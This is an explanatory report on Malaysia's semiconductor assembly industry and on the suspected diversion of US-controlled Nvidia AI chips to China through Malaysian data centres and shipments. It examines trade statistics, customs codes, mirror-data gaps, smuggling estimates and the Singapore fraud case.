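# Malaysia as a chip assembly hub and the diversion of controlled AI chips: what the trade record implies for export controls

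## Malaysia's chip industry and the trade in AI servers

Malaysia has assembled and tested chips since the early 1970s and is one of the world's main centres for this work. In assembly and test, the last stage of chipmaking, factories cut finished silicon into single chips, package them, connect them and check that they work. In the past few years Malaysia has also come to host a large number of servers containing AI chips, the processors that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The best known are the data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) from the American company Nvidia.

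The United States restricts the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. US officials suspect that some have reached China through Malaysia, inside servers whose sellers or buyers had declared another destination. Chinese companies have also rented such chips in Malaysian data centres, which gives them the computing power without moving the hardware. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries. Whether such controls can work depends on what customs records show, who inspects the data centres, and what Malaysian officials can and will do. It depends first on knowing which goods are at issue, because people often confuse Malaysia's two chip businesses in public debate.

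### What Malaysia makes

A chip begins as a design, a set of files that specify the positions of billions of transistors and the wiring between them. Nvidia, AMD and many others design chips but own no factories to make them. A plant called a fab prints the design onto a round silicon wafer, layer by layer, over months. The most advanced fabs cost tens of billions of dollars, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) runs most of them. The wafer then goes to assembly and test. Machines saw it into small rectangles called dies, attach each die to a base, connect the two with fine wires or beads of solder, seal the packages and run current through them to find the faulty ones. Some chip companies do this in their own plants, while others hire contractors known as OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test firms). Finally, electronics manufacturers mount the packaged chips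 on circuit boards and build the boards into phones, cars or servers.

Malaysia's chip industry is strongest in assembly and testing. The country has a few fabs, including a large Infineon plant for power chips, but none makes leading-edge processors, and its design firms are small. Economy Minister Akmal Nasrullah Mohd Nasir said Malaysia accounts for around 13% of world assembly, testing and packaging and ranks sixth among semiconductor exporters, according to Xinhua's *E&E sector continues to drive Malaysia's exports, official says* (2026). Malaysian officials have used the 13% figure for years, and the minister did not say whether it measures value, volume or capacity, so it is best taken as an order of magnitude.

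The oldest cluster is on Penang, an island state in the north-west with a strip of mainland, where Intel opened an assembly plant in 1972. AMD, Hewlett-Packard, Bosch and others arrived in the same decade, and local contractors such as Inari Amertron grew up around them. Kulim, a short drive inland in the state of Kedah, has the newer and larger plots, including the site of Infineon's fab. Two of the bigger Malaysian OSATs, Unisem and Carsem, are in Ipoh, to the south. DOSM's *Kenyataan Media bagi Statistik Eksport Import Mengikut Negeri Jun 2026* (2026), a statement on trade by state from the national statistics department, shows that Penang accounted for 48.9% of all Malaysian exports in June 2026. It also accounted for RM39.0 billion of the RM55.6 billion increase in Malaysian exports from a year earlier.

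Malaysian statisticians count chips among electrical and electronic (E&E) products. The trade ministry, MITI, which also administers the country's export-control law, publishes the monthly totals. MITI's *July 2026 Trade Performance* (2026) reports E&E exports of RM563.65 billion for January to July 2026, up from RM391.82 billion in the same months of 2025. In July alone, they were RM95.65 billion (about US$23 billion), or 49.4% of Malaysia's total exports. Xinhua's *Malaysia's exports surge 61.1 pct in October to record high* (2026) reported total exports of RM239.20 billion for October, with E&E exports RM58.51 billion higher than in October 2025. These figures are values in ringgit, so they can rise because of higher chip prices as well as larger shipments.

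Chips make up about 65% of E&E exports, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes nearly RM800 billion in electronics exports in 2026* (2026). The headline forecast, from June, looks out of date. If E&E exports in August and September only matched July's, the year's total passed RM800 billion before the end of October.

Part of the surge comes from AI. Semiconductor exports rose 61.6% in the first five months of 2026, and Malaysia's trade promotion agency credited demand from AI infrastructure, as Xinhua's *Malaysia's trade surplus hits record high in first 5 months* (2026) reported. Data centres also need large numbers of power regulators, memory, network chips and ordinary processors, many of which Malaysian plants package, so the increase does not mean that Malaysia was shipping AI chips on that scale.

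The business also depends heavily on imports. Malaysia imported RM425.22 billion of E&E goods in the first seven months of 2026, about 75 sen for every ringgit of E&E goods it exported, according to MITI. Its plants bring in wafers and dies and ship out packaged chips. Much of this trade is with the United States, since American companies own many of the plants and may send dies to their own factory in Penang and take the finished chips back. Malaysian exports to the United States rose 58.3% to RM206.59 billion in those seven months, making it Malaysia's largest national market, ahead of Singapore. E&E goods head MITI's list of products behind the rise, although the ministry's headline tables do not separate chips from other electronics by country. Imports from the United States fell 13.0% to RM74.70 billion. Washington is therefore dealing with a country that its own chip companies rely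 on and whose biggest customer is the United States.

### One chip's road to Johor

Nvidia's data-centre chips are made differently, and Malaysia plays no part in most of the process. Nvidia designs its Blackwell GPUs, which it began to ship in late 2024, largely in California and sends the files to TSMC. TSMC prints the dies, mostly in Taiwan. Each die is close to the largest size that TSMC's machines can expose in one piece. The next stage, packaging, generally takes place outside Malaysia too. Each GPU consists of two large dies and eight stacks of fast memory, which must sit so close together, with so many connections between them, that ordinary packaging is inadequate. TSMC joins them on a thin connecting layer by a process it calls CoWoS, and does most of this work in Taiwan as well. The memory comes mainly from South Korea.

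Contract manufacturers then build the server. The Taiwanese companies Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are among the largest, with plants in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States. A common server model holds eight GPUs together with ordinary processors, network cards and cooling. It weighs well over a hundred kilograms but costs several hundred thousand dollars, so it usually travels by air.

A server may be billed to one country and shipped to another. The buyer could be a Singapore cloud company that rents space in another company's data center in Malaysia, for example. In March 2025 Fortune reported that customers using Singapore as their billing location generated about 18% of Nvidia's revenue, while shipments to Singapore accounted for only 1–2%. Regional headquarters and central purchasing are enough to explain such a gap, but it does make a billing address poor evidence of where a chip is.

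Servers arrive at Kuala Lumpur's airport, or at Singapore's and then cross the border by lorry. A freight forwarder, which handles transport and paperwork for the owner, files the customs declaration. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). In Johor, the state facing Singapore, technicians install the server in a rack, connect it to power and cooling, and hand over control to a customer who may never visit Malaysia. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export AI chips of US origin.

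The trade statistics by state are consistent with this account of two separate flows, but they cover goods of every kind and so cannot confirm it. Applying DOSM's percentages to the national totals for June 2026 gives Penang exports of about RM87 billion and imports of about RM46 billion, as expected of a place that adds value to components and ships them on. Johor exported about RM31 billion and imported about RM39 billion, and its imports were RM11.9 billion higher than a year earlier. Servers that arrive and stay would produce a deficit like Johor's, but so would imports of building materials, fuel or factory machinery.

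### The data-centre boom

Johor had land, power and water at prices that Singapore could not match, and it lies close enough to share Singapore's undersea cables. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, developers began to look to Johor. Demand for AI computing then made data centres an industry in their own right. In 2021 they accounted for RM1.25 billion of approved investment in Malaysia, or 0.4% of the total. In the first half of 2026, Teoh reported, they accounted for RM95.8 billion, or 43.9%. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) put the investment attracted since 2021 at nearly US$100 billion. Approval comes before spending, and some approved projects are never built, so these sums are a better measure of planned investment than of actual construction. The older E&E industry is still much larger, with exports in July alone about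 equal to those six months of data centre approvals.

Who uses the capacity matters more for export controls than its size. According to Teoh, people in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market. They can only estimate the share because Malaysian regulations do not require data centres to disclose their end users. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and caps their Chinese business at 49% of the services they offer, but the cap is a contract term that Nvidia may enforce or waive.

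The boom had already faltered when the US rule took effect. Bankers told Teoh in mid-November that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stopped while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. The Straits Times reports in *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) that on 6 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he had told two ministers to ask chip manufacturers how the restrictions would affect them, since tens of thousands of workers could be affected. He spoke of semiconductors, data centres and AI together, but most of the jobs are in assembly and test, while the restrictions apply mainly to AI chips and the data centres that run them. How many Penang jobs are exposed depends on how far US rules cover chips packaged in Malaysian plants, which is a separate legal question.

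### Where the two trades meet

The two trades partly overlap. Some Malaysian factories build servers. NationGate in Penang has assembled machines with Nvidia GPUs, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has a plant in Johor. This business is lawful and ordinary, but it means that AI chips can enter the country as components and leave inside a finished product with a new description and serial number. Intel has also been investing in advanced packaging in Penang, the kind of work that AI chips need.

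They also share transport routes. Packaged chips are light and valuable, so they go by air, as do most AI servers, through the same cargo terminals and often with the same forwarders. Many electronics plants are in free zones, fenced areas that Malaysian law treats as outside the customs territory for most purposes. A company there can bring goods in, work on them and send them out again without paying duty and with lighter formalities. This suits a factory that handles millions of imported dies, but it would also suit a warehouse that relabels servers.

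A diversion large enough to lead to a prosecution would hardly show in Malaysia's export totals. Early in 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about the final users of their goods. Fortune reported that the transactions came to around US$390 million, which is some RM1.6 billion at the exchange rate of November 2026. Malaysia's E&E exports averaged about RM3 billion a day in July 2026, so the transactions equalled about half a day's exports. Any customs inspection thorough enough to find such a diversion at the border would risk delaying the trade that provides half of the country's export income.

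### Why Washington restricts AI chips, and the terms it uses

The United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips as a class to China in October 2022. It said such chips help to design weapons, including nuclear ones, process intelligence, guide autonomous systems and carry out mass surveillance. Officials of both parties have also said they want to keep America's lead in AI. Chips are a convenient target for controls because a handful of companies make the best ones, nearly all using some American technology, and because chips, unlike software, must be physically carried across borders. Nvidia and other critics say the controls cost American firms sales and push China to build its own chip industry. Washington has changed its position more than once on which chips to allow. It began to pay serious attention to South-East Asia in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek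 released AI models that matched much costlier rivals. According to Fortune, US officials were reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia chips through Singapore. DeepSeek has said it acquired Nvidia chips before the controls applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules, grants licences and investigates breaches. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties that may not receive specified US-controlled goods without a licence. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, has been on the list since 2019. A listing is an administrative measure based on a finding of risk, not a conviction, and requires no trial.

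If a factory in Taiwan sends a server to a company in Johor, and the company sends it on to Shenzhen six months later, the first shipment is an export from Taiwan. The second is a re-export, which means that goods from one foreign country are sent on to another. US law can apply to both shipments, although neither passes through the United States, because it covers certain foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. If the server had only changed aircraft in Kuala Lumpur on its way to China, that would be transshipment, and if it had stayed on board while the aircraft refuelled, that would be transit. Transshipment was the concern in March 2025, when Malaysia's then trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that Washington wanted his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship", as Fortune reported.

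Diversion means delivery to a user, place or use other than the one declared or permitted, whatever the route. If the Johor company had told its supplier that the server would stay in Johor, shipping it to Shenzhen is diversion. If the company keeps the server and rents it over the network to a customer in Shenzhen, that is remote access. The chips remain at their declared location, and whether the arrangement breaks a rule depends on the customer and the licence terms.

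Re-exporting is normal in itself, and in Malaysia it is growing fast. Re-exports reached RM38.2 billion in December 2025, up 35.0% from a year earlier, and made up 25.0% of the country's exports, according to DOSM (2026). Bernama's *Malaysia's 2025 Total Trade Exceeded RM3 Trillion, Its Highest* reports that total exports grew 6.6% in 2025, while domestic exports, the goods Malaysia produces itself, grew only 2.2%. By subtraction, re-exports accounted for about three-quarters of the increase in total exports.

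## What trade statistics can and cannot show

Malaysia's published re-export total covers goods of every kind, so it does not show how many AI chips entered the country and left again. Analysts instead compare what Malaysia and its trading partners each recorded under the product codes used for AI servers, looking for goods that appear in only one side's records. This method has revealed a gap of about US$3 billion between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade in 2024 and 2025. How strong the gap is as evidence depends on how customs offices compile the figures.

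### The product codes

Customs offices in nearly every country classify goods by the Harmonized System, a list of product codes kept by the World Customs Organization. The first six digits of a code mean the same thing in every country that uses the system, and each country may add more digits for its own tariff. Four codes matter most for AI hardware.

| Code | Scope, in short | AI goods under it | Other goods under it |
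|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Integrated circuits that are processors or controllers | Packaged GPUs not yet on a board | Phone and PC processors, car microcontrollers |
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers, with or without storage | Complete AI servers | Ordinary servers, desktop computers sold without a screen |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Accelerator cards, in some countries | Many other add-in cards |
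| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Boards carrying GPUs | Motherboards, cases, heat sinks |

Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, an article on Taiwanese export data, places Nvidia's servers under 8471.50 and its boards under 8473.30. The social media post behind the article reported a pattern consistent with AI chips under 8471.80. Customs offices can reasonably disagree about whether an accelerator card is a "unit" or a "part", and a rack shipped as a complete system may fall under 8471.49. The safest approach is to add the codes together, which captures more of the AI hardware but also many other products.

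No customs code covers only controlled chips. The codes classify goods by type, while the US rules depend mainly on how fast a chip calculates, which an ordinary customs declaration does not record. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs shares a six-digit code with one that runs a company's payroll. Laptops have their own six-digit code, so Tom's Hardware's warning that the codes alone could not separate AI servers from cheap laptops is true only of the four-digit heading, 8471.

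In Malaysia the processor code is the least useful of the four, because the assembly plants constantly import and export chips. South Korea's chip exports to Malaysia rose 99.3% in the first ten months of 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Malaysia Ranks First in Korean Semiconductor Export Growth*. The newspaper links the rise to Malaysia's role as a centre for back-end work (assembly and test). When a total can double for such reasons, people looking for smuggled GPUs can read it as confirming whatever they already expected.

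Many countries publish weight or unit counts alongside value, which helps a little in distinguishing AI servers from ordinary ones. An eight-GPU server worth US$250,000 and weighing 130 kilograms comes to about US$1,900 a kilogram, while an ordinary server worth US$10,000 and weighing 25 kilograms comes to US$400. If the average value per kilogram under 8471.50 jumps, AI servers have probably become a larger part of the mix, although higher memory prices would also raise it. A few hundred AI servers can still go unnoticed among tens of thousands of ordinary ones, and an exporter who understates the value makes the ratio unreliable.

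### Two records of one shipment

A shipment should normally appear twice in trade statistics, as an export from the country it left and as an import to the country it reached. Economists have long compared the two records, a method they call mirror statistics, to look for smuggling and tariff evasion. UN Comtrade, the United Nations trade database, holds both records in a common format.

The importing and exporting countries' figures seldom match, even when everyone reports honestly. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value and exporting countries leave them out, though this adds only a few per cent for goods as expensive as servers. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January and be counted in different years. Differences in how countries identify their trading partners cause more trouble. By UN convention, importing countries record where goods were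 made, whereas exporting countries record the last destination they know of. If a factory in Johor builds a server and sells it to a Hong Kong distributor, who resells it to Shenzhen, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong and China an import from Malaysia. If a Malaysian buyer instead ships a Taiwanese-built server to Shenzhen with truthful papers, China may record an import from Taiwan.

Goods count as re-exports only if they leave Malaysia in essentially the same state as they arrived. A server that a Malaysian factory built around imported, controlled GPUs would therefore count as a domestic export, and a search limited to re-exports would miss it.

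Trade statistics exclude goods that merely pass through a country, so a pallet that changes aircraft in Kuala Lumpur on its way to China adds nothing to Malaysia's imports or exports. International guidance is to count goods that enter and leave free zones, but a consignment that is relabeled in a zone warehouse and leaves under transshipment papers can be mistaken for goods in transit and left out.

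False declarations create further errors and gaps in trade statistics. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized servers declared as "computer components", with Malaysia listed as a transit point (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a second consignment, declared as electric components. If customs had let the servers through, the statistics would have recorded them under the wrong code or, as transit cargo, omitted them.

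Exporters have a stronger motive to conceal diverted servers than Chinese importers do. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes, so a Chinese importer may describe a server correctly even if the exporter disguised it. The importer still has a reason to understate the server's value, since China charges value-added tax on imports. Mirror statistics, which compare Malaysia's export records with China's import records, are worth trying because diverted servers should tend to appear in the Chinese records and be missing from the Malaysian ones.

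### Servers into Malaysia

Taiwan's records are the best starting point for measuring the inflow, because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips there and Taiwanese contractors build many of the servers. American records are less useful because the hardware often does not pass through the United States. Malaysia's imports from the United States fell in the first seven months of 2026 while its data-centre industry was still expanding.

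Much of the news coverage relied on a series that the X user kakashiii111 compiled from Taiwanese government data. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* both used it and also gave figures for a category they called computer or computing systems.

| Period | Category shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia | Value | Source |
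|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Computing systems | US$3.4 million, implied by growth rate | Tom's Hardware |
| March 2024 | Computing systems | US$400 million, implied by growth rate | Tom's Hardware |
| All of 2024 | GPUs | US$4.88 billion | TrendForce |
| January and February 2025 | GPUs | US$1.75 billion, by subtraction | Tom's Hardware |
| March 2025 | GPUs | US$1.96 billion | Tom's Hardware |
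| March 2025 | Computing systems | US$1.87 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| March 2025 | Computer systems | US$2.40 billion | TrendForce |
| April 2025 | GPUs | US$2.74 billion | TrendForce |

GPU imports in the first four months of 2025 came to US$6.45 billion, more than in all of 2024. The three values for March 2025 differ by as much as half a billion dollars, which is more than the total computing-systems trade in March 2024. The growth rates differ even more. From March 2023, the GPU series grew by about 3,400% and the computing-systems series by 55,117%, because they started from roughly US$56 million and US$3.4 million. All the series show an enormous rise, but the percentages in the headlines depend mostly on the tiny starting figure and the choice of category.

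The X post gave two innocent explanations for why so much arrived at once. Buyers may have been rushing to beat US controls due on 15 May 2025, which Washington dropped days beforehand, or factories in Malaysia may have been processing the goods before sending them elsewhere. The second explanation deserves more attention than it received at the time. TrendForce (2025), citing Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*, reported that Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in Johor in 2023 and of motherboards in 2024. The American server maker Super Micro began shipping from new capacity in Johor at the end of 2024, with output of up to 5,000 racks a month. If a tenth of those racks held four eight-GPU servers each, the plant would use 16,000 GPUs a month, worth about half a billion dollars, and could lawfully ship them to data centres in other countries.

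The published figures for later months are broader. Business Today's *Taiwan's Surging Exports Spillover To Malaysia's E&E Sector* (2026) reports that Taiwan's exports to ASEAN countries as a group were 42.2% higher in August 2026 than a year earlier, and its imports from them 77.6% higher, but it does not give separate figures for Malaysia. DOSM reported that Malaysia's imports from Taiwan in December 2025 were only RM1.1 billion higher than a year earlier, while imports from China rose by RM7.9 billion and those from Costa Rica, where Intel has long assembled and tested chips, rose by RM1.5 billion. These figures cover all goods, but they suggest that by then the growth in Malaysia's imports came from many places, and that the Taiwanese surge of early 2025 is a poor guide to what followed.

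China is a large supplier of chips and computer hardware to Malaysia as well as a suspected destination for diverted AI chips. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) lists Malaysia among the top destinations for China's exports of computer hardware and chips in 2025. Some of this equipment may be sent back because it is faulty or surplus, which would add to recorded trade from Malaysia to China without any diversion.

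### Servers out to China

The most direct test of the outflow is a mirror comparison, which checks China's records of the server trade against Malaysia's. Juniewicz made this comparison in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, which the research group Epoch AI published in November 2026. China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded US$0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz calls the pattern consistent with more than US$3 billion of smuggled chips.

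Freight costs cannot explain a sixfold difference, and late arrivals cannot explain much of it over two years. Two other innocent causes might. Malaysian-built servers may have reached China through Hong Kong or Singapore, in which case Malaysia would have recorded them as exports to those places. Or Malaysian exporters may have used the code for computer parts where Chinese importers used the one for servers. But either would explain the whole gap only if Malaysian factories had supplied China with about US$3 billion of legal servers. That is possible but odd, because China makes ordinary servers in vast numbers and sells computer hardware to Malaysia. An analyst could test these explanations by including Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore, combining the codes for servers and parts on both sides, and checking whether the value per kilogram in the Chinese data fits AI servers.

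The gap could also understate diversion. Chinese records would not show servers as imports from Malaysia if they were built in Taiwan and truthfully declared as such, or if they were declared as other goods on both export and import. The comparison is the best statistical evidence that diversion through Malaysia has been large, even if legal trade explains part of the gap, but the US$3 billion figure is not a measurement of smuggled chips.

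A surge in Chinese purchases from Malaysia proves little without the matching Malaysian records, which are missing. China's imports of chipmaking equipment from Malaysia more than doubled in 2025 to US$3.4 billion, compared with about US$2 billion bought directly from the United States, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis of Chinese customs data reported in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. American toolmakers have factories in Malaysia, so much of this may be ordinary trade from those plants.

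Even a gap of this size would be hard to see in Malaysia's trade totals. At the November 2026 exchange rate, US$3.2 billion is about RM13 billion, or RM550 million a month over two years. Xinhua reported total exports of RM1.81 trillion for the first ten months of 2026, or about RM181 billion a month.

Individual shipment records are more specific than aggregate trade statistics because they describe the goods and often name the companies. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for the Washington non-profit C4ADS, used such records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about US$13.4 million, less than half of one per cent of the gap that Juniewicz found, and only some of them involved Malaysia. Kondi counted only chips that the documents named, and says the result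 almost certainly understates the trade. The method mainly finds exporters who were careless or unaware of the ban, because others would not name a banned chip on a customs form.

Serial numbers can link a seized or sighted server to the buyer it was shipped to, which trade totals and product descriptions cannot do. In November 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said the serial numbers on servers reportedly seen in Shanghai matched machines it had shipped to a buyer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to The Star's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). But this method requires someone to see the machine in China and read its serial number.

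Malaysian officials do not have this kind of detail readily available. On 13 November 2026 the trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether any chips brought into Malaysia had since left, as Teoh reported. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament on 1 December that "we don't even know who are importing these chips" and that he had asked Washington for a list, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Import declarations name an importer, but if the codes do not distinguish AI servers from other computers, officials must read the descriptions one by one to find out who imported AI servers. The named importer may also be a forwarder or a leasing company.

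### From dollars to chips to megawatts

Another way to look for missing chips is to check whether Malaysia has enough powered data-centre space for all the chips it bought. Dividing the value of imports by the price per chip, including its share of the server cost, gives an estimate of the number of chips. Multiplying that number by the power each chip needs gives the total power required.

Several reported deals indicate the price per chip. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for at least US$4.6 billion, or about US$34,000 each (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Epoch AI lists other alleged cases that work out at US$25,000 to US$31,000 per chip at manufacturers' prices. The 56 restricted chips that Kondi found in the purchases of Chinese universities and institutes were worth about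 US$30,000 each. A central figure of US$32,000 is reasonable, with a range of US$25,000 to US$40,000.

An H100 server with eight GPUs draws up to about 10 kilowatts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip once network equipment is included. Newer Blackwell chips need about 1.8 kilowatts each but also cost more, so the value of hardware per megawatt changes less than either power or price per chip. On the central assumptions, that value is about US$23 million per megawatt. Grunewald estimates that US$2.5 billion of servers would need over 100 megawatts, which is a similar ratio.

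The Taiwanese GPU series totals US$11.3 billion from January 2024 to April 2025. Any estimate of the share that was AI hardware for data centres, rather than gaming cards and other products, is a guess.

| Case | Share that is AI hardware | Price per chip | Chips | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | US$40,000 | 142,000 | 200 MW |
| Middle | 75% | US$32,000 | 265,000 | 370 MW |
| High | 100% | US$25,000 | 453,000 | 630 MW |

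Malaysia's reported data center capacity in November 2026 was about 1.4 gigawatts. That is enough to power the chips in every case, with room for the ordinary cloud servers that share the data centers, so these numbers cannot establish that any chips were missing.

The import series ends 18 months before the capacity figure, and extending it changes the result. If imports after April 2025 fell back to the monthly average of 2024, the total by the end of October 2026 would be US$18.6 billion, and the middle case would need about 610 megawatts. If they continued at the average of early 2025, the total would be US$40.3 billion, and the middle case would need about 1,320 megawatts. The second result depends on the assumption that a four-month surge lasted almost two years, so it would not be strong evidence of diversion, even though it would leave hardly any capacity for other servers.

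Capacity is just as uncertain. Operators may quote the power available to the computers or to the whole building. If the 1.4 gigawatts is for whole buildings, cooling might leave only 1.1 gigawatts for servers. Some of the capacity may be empty, and some of the imported chips may be in warehouses, not yet installed in racks. The Taiwanese series excludes chips from Mexico or the United States, while GPUs re-exported in Malaysian-built servers should be subtracted from the total.

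Even before accounting for those problems, the low and high cases differ by about 310,000 chips. The US$3.2 billion in Juniewicz's comparison would buy about 100,000 chips at US$32,000 each, which would need 140 megawatts, or a tenth of national capacity. At the same price, the US$390 million of transactions in Singapore's fraud case would buy about 12,000 chips, which would need 17 megawatts. Diversion several times larger than any alleged so far in Malaysia could therefore go unnoticed in a national balance.

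The same arithmetic works far better on a single buyer. US prosecutors have charged people linked to Super Micro with diverting servers to China, and a Bangkok company reportedly received at least US$2.5 billion of them. Grunewald points out that these servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, when all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors similarly argue in the indictment that the buyer could not have stored or used so many machines. An investigator who knows which sites a company rents, and how much power each contract provides, can reject an implausible order before it ships. Malaysia's national capacity can't be used for this check because it is too large and too many firms share it.

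### Estimates of all smuggling to China

Researchers estimate total chip diversion mainly from known cases and the black market in China, then guess how much they are missing. Trade statistics play a smaller part in these estimates.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the first estimate on this scale. Its median is about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many times and records the spread of results. The model includes two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, which would matter most in Malaysia, smugglers set up working cloud companies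 abroad, place large orders directly with server makers and re-export a portion.

As a separate check, the CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate, and several may advertise the same servers.

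Epoch AI extended the work to the end of 2025 and estimated that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of the H100, so one Blackwell GPU counts for more than two. Epoch AI's median estimate for the number of actual chips is 466,000.

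Epoch AI made separate estimates of diversion and resale. For diversion, its researchers listed public allegations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for claims that may be false or overstated, and scaled the result up for undetected cases. They put the share of diversion that is detected at 10% to 80%, with a median near 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result depends mostly on this guess. If the known cases came to 100,000 chips, a detection rate of 10% would imply a total of a million, and a rate of 80% only 125,000. For resale, they multiplied the number of Chinese vendors, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the chips each might sell in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents for diversion and 700,000 for resale.

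| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled by end of 2025 | H100-equivalents by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems because they share sources. ChinaTalk's analyst projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, and all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. Juniewicz's comparison of customs records is valuable partly because it uses none of this material.

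News since April 2026 has both weakened and strengthened the evidence of diversion. Chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed make up 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Grunewald reports that Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of the company's chips after visiting more warehouses, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, well over a third of the total should come off the list. Grunewald also cites press reports, based on two people's accounts, that an executive linked to Megaspeed helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would exceed all the chips on Epoch AI's list, and nobody has said how far the two overlap.

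None of the three estimates gives a share for Malaysia. The Super Micro case accounts for half of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, and its buyer was reportedly in Thailand. The main link to Malaysia is Megaspeed's data centres there. Epoch AI counted only hardware that physically entered China, so its count excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent in those data centres.

The US$3.2 billion customs gap would represent roughly 100,000 chips, about a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000, or between a tenth and a half across Epoch AI's range. If Chinese importers declared values closer to black-market prices, which Epoch AI puts at up to twice the manufacturer's, the gap could represent as few as 50,000 chips, which would halve those shares.

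## Tracing server shipments through Malaysia

Police, customs officers and prosecutors in three countries have described specific consignments that went through Malaysia or were on their way through it, which cannot be identified from a gap in trade totals. Most of these cases are unfinished. The largest is still before the courts in Singapore, and Malaysian officials have not named the owner or destination of the servers they seized in 2026.

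### The Singapore fraud case

An anonymous tip-off led Singapore to investigate servers that local companies had bought and sent to Malaysia. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie were the chief executive and head of sales of Aperia International, part of a group of Singapore technology companies. The third man, Li Ming, is a Chinese national who police say controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

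Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said that the American server makers Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies based in Singapore, and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. He said officials did not know whether the servers had stayed there, and that they "may contain" Nvidia chips (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). Press reports in 2025 put the value of the transactions at around US$390 million.

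The fraud charges concern what the buyers told the suppliers. A server maker needs to know who will use a machine with controlled chips, because whether US rules require a licence can depend on the customer. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 Wei, Woon and Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, falsely told Dell, Super Micro and the Taiwanese maker Asus that a company in the Aperia group would be the end user. They accuse Li of telling Super Micro twice in November 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them to other companies.

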